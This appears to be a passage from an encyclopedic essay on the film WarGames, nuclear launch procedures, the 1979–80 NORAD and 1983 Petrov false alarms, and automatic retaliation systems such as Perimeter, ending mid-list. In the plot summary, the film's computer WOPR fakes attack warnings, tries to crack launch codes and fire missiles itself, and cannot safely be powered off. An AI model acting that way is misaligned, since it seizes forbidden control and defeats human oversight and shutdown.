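# WarGames and automated nuclear launch: refused orders, false alarms and humans in the loop

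## The missile officer's refusal and the film's case for a computer

John Badham's *WarGames* (1983) is an American thriller about a Seattle teenager who breaks into a military computer, starts what he thinks is a game and brings the United States close to nuclear war. In a short prologue before the boy appears, two Air Force officers receive an order to fire nuclear missiles, one refuses, and the military responds by giving the crews' job to a computer. The people who built nuclear forces during the Cold War had to decide whether a launch order should need a person to carry it out, and proposals to use artificial intelligence in nuclear command have reopened that question.

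Launching nuclear missiles in response to a warning of attack involves three human acts: judging whether the warning is true, deciding to launch, and carrying out the order. In the United States, different people do these things in different places, and the officers in the prologue only carry out the order.

### The opening scene

Mandel (2021), in *Is this a game, or is it real?*, follows the sequence closely. Two men arrive in a blizzard at a farmhouse that conceals an underground control centre, and lock themselves behind a foot of steel. During routine checks, a faulty switch sets off an alarm, which they silence by tapping the indicator. A second alarm comes with a coded message. The officers find that it matches the codes they hold, which by the rules makes it a genuine order, and each puts a key into his console.

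The senior man, Captain Lawson, tries to raise a higher headquarters, gets nobody, and says that he wants someone on the telephone before he kills 20 million people. He takes his hand from the key and apologises. His deputy points a pistol at him and shouts at him to turn it. The film cuts away before either man does anything more. Frame Rated's *WARGAMES (1983)* gives Lawson's figure as 70 million, perhaps through confusion with a later scene, transcribed in Movie Mistakes' *WarGames (1983)*, where the hero reads a projection of 72 million dead off his screen.

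The next scene takes place at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that detects and assesses attacks on North America by air or missile. There the audience learns that the order was a drill and that 22 per cent of the crews, including Lawson's, failed to launch. Free Press Houston's *War Games* (2007) and the fan-written wiki TV Tropes both give that figure, and Frame Rated's "some 20%" looks like a rounding. John McKittrick, a civilian computer specialist, proposes to get the men "out of the loop". He complains that missiles would lie in their silos because commanders refuse to turn their keys "when the computer tells them to". Another official corrects him, saying that the president gives the order. McKittrick replies that a surprise attack would leave the president barely enough time to decide, and that once the president has decided, the computers should take over.

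General Beringer, who commands NORAD in the film, objects. He sleeps better knowing that there are men in the silos, and he does not trust the machine. McKittrick answers that people will keep control, but only at the top. McKittrick wins the argument, and the crews' job goes to WOPR (War Operation Plan Response), a computer that runs simulated nuclear wars around the clock and searches for ways to improve its score. The writers based Beringer on James Hartinger, who commanded NORAD at the time and apparently shared the objection. Lawrence Lasker, who wrote the film with Walter Parkes, recalled in MEL Magazine that Hartinger loved the message about keeping humans in the loop.

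The rest of the plot follows from WOPR's inability to tell a simulation from a war. The teenager, David Lightman, reaches it by modem and picks "Global Thermonuclear War" from a list of games, and for a few minutes NORAD's staff mistake the simulated Soviet attack on their screens for a real one. They discover the error, but WOPR keeps playing and sends them more false signs of Soviet aggression, ending in a full missile attack that both satellite and radar operators report as real. David and the machine's designer, Stephen Falken, persuade Beringer to wait for the first impacts, which never come. WOPR then tries to work out the launch codes and fire the missiles itself. The staff can't safely cut its power, because the silos would treat a shutdown as the destruction of NORAD and launch. David and Falken have WOPR play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have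 no winner and stops trying to launch.

### How a real order reaches the missiles

Only the president could authorise the launch of a Minuteman, an American intercontinental missile still in service today. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the steps to a launch from Delta One, a control centre that is now a museum. Satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines, or coastal radars watching for missiles fired by submarines, would give warning of an attack, and NORAD would inform the president. If the president ordered a launch, an alarm would sound in the control centre and a coded message would come over the speaker. The two officers of the launch crew would check that the message was authentic, open a small red safe, take out two keys and count down together. The launch switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. The missiles would still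 not launch until a second "vote" arrived from another control centre or an airborne command post.

The crew's part would take less than five minutes, and the missiles would take about another half hour to reach the Soviet Union. Soviet land-based missiles would take about as long to reach the United States, and missiles from a submarine near the coast would take much less. To launch its missiles before incoming warheads destroy them, the United States would have to detect and assess the attack, hold a conference with the president and transmit the order within that flight time. Launching after sensors indicate an attack but before its warheads land is called launch on warning. It saves missiles in fixed silos from destruction on the ground, but the president must act on sensor data because nothing has yet exploded.

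NORAD provides warning in this chain and has no missiles to hand over to a computer. TV Tropes lists NORAD's control of missiles among the film's liberties, since a separate organisation, Strategic Air Command, handled the response until 1992. Because the script puts both functions in one room, the machine that officials installed to turn launch keys is also in a position to judge warnings.

### McKittrick's argument, premise by premise

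With the jokes and the shouting taken out, McKittrick's case runs as follows.

1. Deterrence works only if an attacker is certain of retaliation.
2. Some launch crews will refuse a valid order.
3. A computer will not refuse.
4. So a computer should replace the crews.

Frame Rated gives the usual reasoning behind the first premise. Each side holds back because it expects a devastating reply, and it would lose that expectation if it could hope to destroy the other side's missiles before they launched. This is a good reason to want retaliation to be likely, but a weaker reason to want it to be certain. In 1983 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, along with bombers and with submarines that the Soviet Union could not reliably find. If 22 per cent of the Minutemen had stayed in their silos, 780 would still have launched, and it is hard to picture a Soviet leader who would be deterred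 by 1,000 missiles but not by 780. McKittrick's best reply is that few silos would survive a successful first strike, so refusals among the remaining crews would matter more. Even then, the submarines would be untouched, and silo crews do not control them.

The second premise is an empirical claim, and the film's number is fiction. No public source gives a refusal rate for real American crews, and it is not obvious how anyone could measure one. Crews rehearse launches constantly, but in simulators. University of Arkansas Press' *Appendix 4.1 Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (2016) records that Minuteman trainees went through 25 to 30 simulator sessions, on tasks from reporting a fault at a missile site to launching a whole squadron. An officer who turns a key in a simulator shows only that he knows the procedure. To learn whether he would kill millions of people, the Air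 Force would have to deceive him at a real console, as thoroughly as the film's drill deceives Lawson.

The Air Force does guard against refusal. *The myth of the big red button*, an article by Wiese from the Air Force's own 90th Missile Wing, describes the Personnel Reliability Program, under which monitors check that everyone with access to nuclear weapons is mentally and physically fit for the work. The programme screens out people who might try to launch without an order, as well as those "less likely to turn keys when ordered". One would therefore expect the crews on duty to refuse less often than a random pair of officers. Nobody outside the Air Force can say how much less often, and possibly nobody inside it can either.

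The best-known example of this selection is Major Harold Hering. In 1973 Hering, a decorated rescue pilot from the Vietnam War, was training as a Minuteman officer at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California when he asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course, held that a missile officer didn't need to know the answer, and discharged him in 1975 after a board found that he had failed to show acceptable qualities of leadership. Hering is sometimes wrongly cited as an officer who disobeyed a launch order. He doubted the safeguards on the decision to launch, while Lawson doubts that the order in front of him reflects a real war. But the Air Force's answer applies to both men, because it makes the crew responsible for confirming that an order is authentic and leaves others to judge whether it is wise. One case can't show how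 many serving officers privately shared the doubt, especially since it gave them a reason to keep quiet.

### What 22 per cent would do to a squadron

Even if the film's figure were right and 22 per cent of crews refused to launch, their missiles would not necessarily lie idle, because other Minuteman crews could fire them. The characters at the NORAD meeting assume that only the crew assigned to a missile can launch it.

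A Minuteman squadron has 50 missiles and five control centres, the layout that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuke Field Vigilance* describes at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. Each centre normally looks after ten missiles, but its authority reaches further. According to Twentieth Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*, a key turn sends a vote to any number of the missiles in the crew's squadron, and two different votes enable a launch. Any two of the five crews are therefore enough. If each crew refuses with probability 0.22, independently of the others, the launch fails only when all five refuse or when exactly one votes:

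P(launch) = 1 − 0.22⁵ − 5 × 0.78 × 0.22⁴ ≈ 0.990

The chance that all five crews refuse is about 0.0005, and the chance that four refuse and one votes to launch is about 0.009. So the refusal rate that alarms everyone in the film would stop a squadron's launch about one time in a hundred. If an airborne command post supplied the second vote, only one willing crew would be needed, and the chance of a launch would rise to 99.95 per cent. Wiese reports that several centres together can also override one that goes beyond refusing and tries to inhibit an authorised launch.

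The result would change if the 22 per cent were the share of individual officers who refuse. A crew would vote to launch only if both members were willing, which has a probability of 0.78² ≈ 0.61, and the squadron would launch about 92 per cent of the time.

The result depends much more on the assumption that crews decide independently, which is the weak point of the calculation. Crews in one squadron have the same training, hear the same message and have read the same newspapers, so nearly all of them will find an order credible after weeks of crisis and odd on a quiet Tuesday. If half of all orders seem credible and 4 per cent of crews refuse them, while 40 per cent refuse the odd ones, the average refusal rate is still 22 per cent. But the squadron fails to launch about 4.4 per cent of the time, more than four times as often as before, and almost all of those failures follow odd orders.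 In the extreme case, where the five crews always refuse or comply together, the chance of a launch drops to 78 per cent.

Titan II, an older and larger missile still in service when the film came out, had no such backup. Each missile had its own underground complex and crew, and no neighbouring crew could fire it. A refusal rate of 22 per cent would have left about 12 of the full force of 54 missiles in the ground, as McKittrick feared. The worry behind the film's drill applies better to Titan than to Minuteman, though Titan was by then a small and shrinking part of the arsenal.

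### Always and never

The voting arithmetic holds for any order that passes authentication, including one that a president gives because of a false warning. If independent refusals by 22 per cent of crews hardly weaken retaliation, they also hardly protect anyone from a mistaken launch. In a Minuteman squadron, Lawson would have been a very weak safeguard unless most of his colleagues shared his doubts, though viewers tend to think the officials are foolish to remove him.

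The political scientist Peter Feaver named the underlying conflict the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons should always work when the proper authority orders their use, and they should never go off or be used without such an order. In Wiese's article, the Air Force's term for the first requirement is "positive control", the ability to launch at the president's command despite any obstacle. Its term for the second is "nuclear surety", the prevention of any launch without that command. Most measures strengthen one and weaken the other. A second key makes a rogue launch harder but also lets one frightened officer stop a proper one. Letting any two centres launch for the whole squadron removes most of that power, but it also means that two rogue crews could threaten fifty missiles, while one crew could threaten none.

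Neither half of the dilemma, as Feaver and the Air Force define it, covers the case that troubles Lawson. A valid order based on a false alarm satisfies "never", because the president did give it. The crew can check the codes, but without satellites or radars it cannot check whether an attack is under way. Lawson reaches for the telephone because he is trying to perform the first of the three acts from the place where people perform the third. His refusal is crude, since it would stop a justified order as surely as a mistaken one, but it happens to be correct in the film, where nobody has attacked.

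McKittrick's third premise, that a computer will not refuse, is true of the narrow task he describes. A device that fires the missiles on receipt of a valid presidential code would need no intelligence, and it would not seek confirmation by telephone. But crews also authenticate the order, watch for faults and guard against intruders, so his conclusion holds only if a replacement can do all this at least as well. There were also less drastic remedies for refusal. The Air Force had the voting rule and the screening programme, and Wiese writes that missiles can be set to accept radio commands from an aircraft, which can launch them even if every crew below ground has been compromised. This bypasses a crew that will not act, while people in the aircraft still carry out the order.

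The machine that the officials in the film install also does far more than turn keys. WOPR plans wars, recommends responses and supplies the pictures from which NORAD judges whether an attack is under way. McKittrick's slip about keys that men should turn "when the computer tells them to" describes this machine better than his assurance that control will stay at the top. He argues for automating the launch, but WOPR is also involved in the warning and the decision. When the false attack fills the screens, no missile officer can prevent the retaliation. Beringer prevents it by doubting the warning and waiting for his bases to report. The empty control centres matter only afterwards, when WOPR goes after the launch codes and no longer needs anyone underground to turn a key.

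## False alarms: NORAD in 1979–80 and Petrov in 1983

In *WarGames*, General Beringer holds back because he doubts what is on his screens. American and Soviet officers had to make the same kind of judgement several times between 1979 and 1983, each time about an attack that was not happening. The American false alarms are well documented, including in a Senate inquiry, a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO, which audits the government for Congress) and memos that the White House and Pentagon later declassified. Most of what outsiders know about the Soviet false alarm comes from the officer who handled it.

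### From sensor to conference call

In 1980 four American command posts watched for missiles: NORAD in Colorado, Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command centre and a reserve centre in Maryland. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that NORAD received data from every sensor. The other three had direct feeds from the infrared satellites and from the radars that look for submarine-launched missiles, but they depended on NORAD for data from the northern radars, which track intercontinental missiles. They also saw NORAD's analysis on a separate display.

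The satellites detect a launch by comparing a source of heat with the infrared signatures of earlier Soviet missiles. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground look similar, and a sensor sensitive enough to detect every launch will also report many of them. Duty officers at the four posts evaluated these reports in missile display conferences. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences and 78 about a possible threat to North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about a possible threat. Over the eighteen months, they considered a possible threat about every four days on average.

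If NORAD's commander thought the threat might be real, the next step was a threat assessment conference. This brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and set off measures to protect bombers and command aircraft. It happened four times in the same period. A third stage, the missile attack conference, would have included the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

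The first of the four, on 3 October 1979, began when a West Coast radar picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the call at four in the morning. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) reported that one radar out of three had indicated, with high confidence, a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. He also wrote that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have started a higher-level call to Brzezinski and the defence secretary. The officers considered making that call but did not.

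### 9 November 1979: a test on the live screens

Five weeks later, the screens at NORAD's underground headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain showed a full Soviet attack. The National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, puts the number of missiles at 1,400. According to the U.S. Space Force, a scheduled software test called for a simulation of World War III on an off-line backup system. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* records that the test data passed into the operational system for three minutes, and that the same picture appeared at SAC and the Pentagon. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the display as the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

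Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) forwarded the account of what followed that Harold Brown, the defence secretary, gave Carter. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was spurious, so they began the alert procedures, and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the direct feeds did not match NORAD's display. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars were also working and had detected none of the more than 200 submarine missiles on the display. Brown wrote that the conference settled the matter less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation counts eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way, perhaps because it starts or stops the count at a different point.

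By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post for nuclear war had taken off without him. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also went on alert. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, while Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft or other nuclear forces had done so. Brown's account is probably more reliable. Although he had an interest in sounding reassuring, he was writing a top-secret memo to a president who could check it, and he admitted the other launches in it.

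Newspapers blamed a technician who had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the simulation was already running on NORAD's computers as part of a test and crossed to the live display for reasons nobody could explain. James Hartinger, the general on whom the film's writers based Beringer, told the Air Force after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure (Hartinger, 1980). He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of money. After the alert, the Air Force built a separate test centre, which cost $16 million according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

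The Air Force Historical Foundation also says the incident inspired *WarGames*. The two are obviously similar, but that doesn't prove the writers got the idea from the incident.

### 3 and 6 June 1980: a failed chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were open. The messages had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own display was unaffected because it received its data by another route, and NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other command posts.

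On 28 May SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. A longer incident followed in the early morning of 3 June, Eastern time. Podvig (2023) reconstructs it in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* from sources that do not always agree.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to board and start their engines |
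| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| 2:29 | With SAC's display clear again, the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon calls a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
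| 2:49 | The Pentagon moves up to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally declares that there is no attack |
| 2:57 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

The officers had good reasons to disbelieve the warning. Hart and Goldwater list three: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. At one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles as having already landed. Defence Secretary Brown said in *False Missile Alerts* (1980) that officers took two to three minutes to recognise the error.

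The alert nevertheless lasted 33 minutes. Hart and Goldwater say that the Pentagon's duty officer called the higher conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this far too generous, and he seems right, because calling that conference sent up the Pacific aircraft eleven minutes after NORAD had judged the data false. The aircraft stayed in the air for hours. The president's command aircraft had taxied into position for take-off before an officer told the crew to wait, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated.

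NORAD then ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and found it on the afternoon of 6 June, when SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles and the Pentagon's showed 6. A software patch meant to catch a repeat did not work. SAC's crews started their engines again, even though everyone now knew that the system produced errors. NORAD rejected the data at once, and the missile display conference ended about four minutes after the first false reading, but SAC's alert lasted 17 minutes, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). GAO lists the incident as another threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, says that it stayed below that level.

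NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, stopped using attack messages to test its lines, and installed a display of what it was transmitting. The Joint Chiefs ordered forces not to move on computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed them. Hart and Goldwater also recommended keeping the job of judging an attack separate from that of responding to it.

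### 26 September 1983: sunlight on clouds

In the 1983 Soviet case, the false alarm came from the sensor itself. Shortly after midnight, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow, where his job was to validate warnings from satellites that had entered service that year. The system raised an alarm for one American missile launch, then for four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite on duty, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were in a straight line at that moment. Their best guess is that high clouds over the base reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor, which registered it as rocket exhaust. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a satellite over the eastern Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from another angle, which fits that explanation.

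Petrov believed that the United States would start a war only with a massive attack, not with five missiles, so he reported the alarm as false. Soviet ground radars could have confirmed this only later, because they gave up to 15 minutes' warning, while the satellites gave perhaps 30. For about 15 minutes, his superiors had only the satellite data and his assessment of it. His reasoning was sensible but not conclusive, because an attacker might begin with a few missiles aimed at the leadership.

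Petrov's authority was limited to judging whether a warning was true or false. He couldn't launch anything, and nobody gave him an order to refuse. Writers who liken him to the film's Captain Lawson confuse judging a warning with carrying out a launch. Petrov may not have been able to keep the alarm from his superiors, because the system probably passed it up the chain automatically. His later account suggests that the General Staff was already calling him for information. At least three more command centres, ending with the General Staff's, would have assessed the warning before anyone acted on it.

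The claim that Petrov saved the world is also true only if Soviet leaders would have launched on warning. The Soviet Union had built its forces mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate. If everyone had believed the warning, it would probably have led to a preliminary command preparing the forces to strike back, with no launch until warheads had exploded on Soviet soil. Forden and colleagues are more cautious and call the launch arrangements of the time unclear. Petrov did the right thing under great pressure, without knowing what would happen if he confirmed the alarm, but it is much less certain that war would have followed than the popular story suggests.

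### An illustration: how much does an alarm prove?

Petrov and the American officers were right to be suspicious, and simple arithmetic shows why. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that the chance of an attack in any given hour is one in a million, that a sensor catches 99 per cent of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm in one hour out of a thousand. In a billion hours there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the sensor would catch 990, and about a million false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore

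990 ÷ (990 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.1 per cent.

If a second sensor had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, both would detect about 980 of the 1,000 attacks, and both would give a false alarm in the same hour only about 1,000 times. When both reported an attack, the chance that it was real would be 980 ÷ 1,980, or about 50 per cent. An alarm from a single sensor would be about as reliable if a crisis raised the chance of attack to one in a thousand per hour.

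| Chance of attack in a given hour | One sensor reports an attack | Two independent sensors report it |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.1% | 50% |
| One in a thousand | 50% | 99.9% |

This is the reasoning behind dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor must report an attack before anyone treats it as confirmed. A sunlit cloud that triggers a heat-sensing satellite will not appear on radar, which tracks solid objects. A second satellite looking from the same angle would add much less. If even one false alarm in a hundred has a cause that affects both sensors, the 50 per cent in the table falls to about 8. The rule also brings the always/never dilemma into the warning system, because two sensors that must agree will miss 2 per cent of attacks where one would miss 1, and the radar's report comes minutes after the satellite's.

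Dual phenomenology protects against sensor errors, but the American errors of 1979 and 1980 entered the system after computers had combined the sensor data. A simulated attack can also include satellite and radar reports that agree perfectly, as WOPR's does. The real officers caught the errors because they could look at the raw feeds as well as NORAD's summary of them.

### Did the system work?

Brown told Carter in 1979 that the events were reassuring, because the design let human judgement override the computer. Hart and Goldwater similarly concluded that in June 1980 the electronics had produced false information, people had evaluated it correctly, and the country had never been close to launching. They also defended SAC for having bomber crews start their engines. Bombers have only minutes to escape an attack, and a crew with its engines running is still many orders away from a nuclear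 strike. Their case is strong, because over eighteen months officers considered 147 possible threats and sent none on to a missile attack conference.

The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), treats the same events as accidents of a kind that complex systems regularly produce. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that the false alerts could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or if relations with Moscow had been tenser. He also argues that officials blamed cheap chips and misplaced tapes rather than the design of the command system, and so learned too little. The Soviet inquiry may have shifted blame in a similar way, since Petrov believed that his investigators had tried to make him the scapegoat for hardware that the military had rushed into service.

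The illustration supports Sagan's point about timing. An officer who dismisses a lone alarm in peacetime is nearly always right, but in a serious crisis the same habit could be wrong half the time. A record of sound judgements from fairly quiet months is therefore weak evidence of how the system would have performed in a crisis. The record is also short. Even if the checks failed in one serious alert out of five, the chance of getting through four unharmed would be 41 per cent.

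Brzezinski's experience is even harder to reconcile with the official view. Robert Gates, a former member of his staff, recounts that Odom woke him at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back. He was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June better fits the hour and the repeated twos in the missile counts, although Gates blames an exercise tape, which belongs to the November story. If the June date is right, the president's closest security adviser still believed in the attack well after staff at the command posts had stopped believing in it. The story is second-hand, and its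 details have clearly changed in retelling. But it describes how a warning could reach the president without going through the conferences on which the official reassurance rested.

Some officials also had doubts. Brown wrote after the June alerts that his confidence in the computers had weakened further, and he worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom wanted an outside commission because he thought the military could not be left to review its failures alone. In 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". On the evidence, the checks worked, but Sagan is right that nobody had tested them under the conditions they were meant for.

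### Could machine learning do better?

The best case for machine learning in early warning is that it could reduce errors like the one Petrov faced. Software that learns from examples could become better than fixed rules at telling sunlight from rocket exhaust, and there are plenty of examples. Forden and colleagues noted in 2000 that Russia had collected more than 15 years of data on natural phenomena that disturb its satellites, and both sides have watched many test launches. In the illustration, cutting one sensor's false alarms by a factor of 100 raises the chance that a peacetime alarm is real from 0.1 per cent to about 9 per cent.

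It would not have helped with the faulty chip, which corrupted messages after the sensors had correctly reported no missiles. Podvig imagines the June officers looking at a sophisticated algorithm's assessment instead of a row of numbers. They had trouble dismissing even random digits, and calling NORAD might not have helped if NORAD did not know how the algorithm had reached its conclusion.

There is also no record of a real nuclear missile attack for a system to learn from. Developers would have to train it on simulated attacks and estimate its detection rate from more simulations. The data that reached NORAD's screens in November 1979 came from a simulated attack designed to look real. A system trained on similar simulations might well have classified it as a real attack with high confidence.

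In March 1980, the sensors correctly detected missile launches, but better detection could not settle what the launches meant. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reported four missiles launched from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, where a Soviet submarine crew was training. The area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, and the officers on the call had to decide whether the Soviet Union was attacking.

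## Automatic retaliation: Cold War studies, Perimeter and later proposals

In *WarGames*, McKittrick wants a computer to replace launch crews because they might refuse an order. Real proposals for automatic retaliation mostly address the risk that no order would come. A Soviet attack might begin with decapitation, the strategists' term for killing the president or cutting communications between Washington and its forces. Missiles could then survive with nobody able to order their launch, and an enemy who expected this would have a reason to strike first.

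### An attack on the command system

By the early 1980s the command system was easier to destroy than many of the weapons it controlled. The New York Review of Books, reviewing Paul Bracken's *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), lists the Pentagon, SAC's headquarters and the stations that received satellite data among the likely early targets. NORAD had moved into its mountain when missiles still missed their targets by miles. By the time Bracken wrote, American missiles landed within about 600 feet of their targets, and Soviet missiles could be nearly as accurate. In a Carter administration exercise that simulated an attack on command posts and communications, the president lost contact with his forces.

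Equipment that survived the blasts might still fail, because a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable electronics. The computer scientist Alan Borning (1987) wrote in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that a 1962 test in the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, 800 miles away.

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, argued in *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) that the command system was too weak for effective retaliation and that this weakness invited a Soviet first strike. He apparently made much the same argument in a study for Congress, which dismayed defence officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panic at the Pentagon* (1986).

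Bracken feared nearly the opposite. He expected isolated commanders to keep firing after their communications had failed, with nobody able to stop them. Both men could be partly right, since a force without central command might be unable to carry out a planned response but still able to destroy dozens of cities. No exercise could settle the matter. Ashton Carter (1985), a physicist who later became defence secretary, warned that even excellent equipment and training might leave some uncertainty about how a nuclear war would go.

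### What the remedies ask of people

Launch on warning addresses decapitation by sending the order while the president is still alive and in contact. It requires warning officers to be right about the attack and the president to decide within minutes. A SAC general told Congress that the option was useful because the enemy could never be certain that the United States would not take it. Blair, whom the National Security Archive (2019) calls the most persistent and best-informed critic of the policy, testified that American forces were in practice geared to launch on warning because they had so little confidence in riding out an attack.

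The physicist Richard Garwin proposed a version that left the president even less to do, for use if American submarines became vulnerable. Once satellites detected a massive attack, the president would only confirm that it was under way, and the response would follow a plan fixed in advance. About 50 Minuteman missiles would take off unarmed, and a coded signal could arm them in flight. Borning objected that the scheme gave up radar confirmation. Soviet officers would also see 50 missiles coming towards them, with no way of knowing that the warheads were unarmed.

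Predelegation means giving commanders below the president authority to use nuclear weapons, in advance and under stated conditions. The president's decision then falls to an officer who may know little except that contact with Washington has been lost. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, write that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. According to the New York Review of Books's summary of Bracken's account, authority would pass to the highest surviving member of the chain of command, and eventually to individual bomber and missile crews. The reviewer concludes that "destroying the button has the same result as pushing it".

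That is probably too simple for the crews. By 1987, according to Borning, every American nuclear weapon except the submarine missiles had a lock that needed a code from higher authority. A bomber crew with permission to attack but no code could not use its nuclear weapons. Bracken's warning about ending a war is harder to answer. If the president and his successors were dead or out of contact, the Soviet Union would have to negotiate a ceasefire with five separate American commands.

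In an automatic launch system, people make decisions only beforehand, when they set the conditions and switch the system on. Borning describes a possible "fail-deadly" arrangement in which forces would launch if they heard nothing for a set period, much as the film's silos would if WOPR lost power.

Blair instead recommended urgent repairs to the command system and, as a long-term goal, a delay of at least 24 hours before any retaliation, so that a president or successor could find out what had happened before choosing a response. But the command network would have to survive for a day under nuclear attack, which Blair's own work had shown to be unlikely. In *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War*, Blair (1993) concluded that both superpowers had done the opposite, combining vulnerable command posts with launch on warning, doubtful sensors and a tendency to delegate. He judged the Soviet system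 to be generally more tightly controlled.

### Swans, the moon and a lawsuit

Bracken worried most about what he called tight coupling, the fast electronic links between warning systems and forces through which an alert on one side could set off an alert on the other. To show how coincidences can build up, he cited the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets were swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on an exercise. People had time to sort this out, but a computer programmed to treat several simultaneous reports as confirmation might have made the coincidence more dangerous.

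Borning's paper explains why better engineering would not remove the problem. On 5 October 1960 NORAD's warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, because a radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon. The designers had not accounted for the moon in the system's specification, so a mathematical proof that the software matched the specification would have left the error in place. Engineers usually find such omissions by running a system under real conditions, but they cannot test these systems in a real nuclear war.

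For the same reason, Borning was unimpressed by Garwin's calculation of the risk of accidental launch. Garwin had shown that even if a thousand random signals a minute reached the missiles, the chance of one matching the firing code would be negligible. His calculation is correct but covers only one way of launching by mistake. It does not count a launch as accidental if a genuine code was sent because of a false warning.

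Like Sagan after him, Borning worried less about an isolated computer error than about one during a crisis. Planners would probably have switched to launch on warning only in a crisis, which he took as an admission that they did not fully trust it. They would then have been relying on it when an error was most dangerous.

Clifford Johnson, a Californian with expertise in computers, took a similar complaint to court. A district court dismissed an early suit in July 1984, according to the transcript of a Ninth Circuit hearing in *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985). In a later case, he argued that launch on warning depended on error-prone computers and took decisions about war away from Congress and the president. A district court dismissed that case too, this time as a political question unsuited to judges. In *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on the different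 ground that Johnson had no standing to sue, because the injury he feared was hypothetical and he shared it with everyone else. The appeal judges did not examine how the launch system worked, so their ruling is not evidence for or against his description of it.

### Perimeter, step by step

The Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, to retaliate if an attack destroyed its leadership. Often called Dead Hand in the West, it entered service in 1985. Schwartz and Horowitz summarise how it worked, and David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) gives a fuller account, based largely on Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on the system.

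1. Soviet leaders would switch Perimeter on in a crisis. In peacetime it could not start a launch.
2. Sensors would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as ground shocks, radiation and changes in air pressure.
3. If they found any, the system would test its communications link to the leadership. If the link was working, the decision stayed with the leaders.
4. If the link was dead, launch authority would pass to duty officers in a protected bunker.
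5. If the officers went ahead, they would launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters in place of warheads. As these flew across the country, they would broadcast launch orders to the missiles that had survived.

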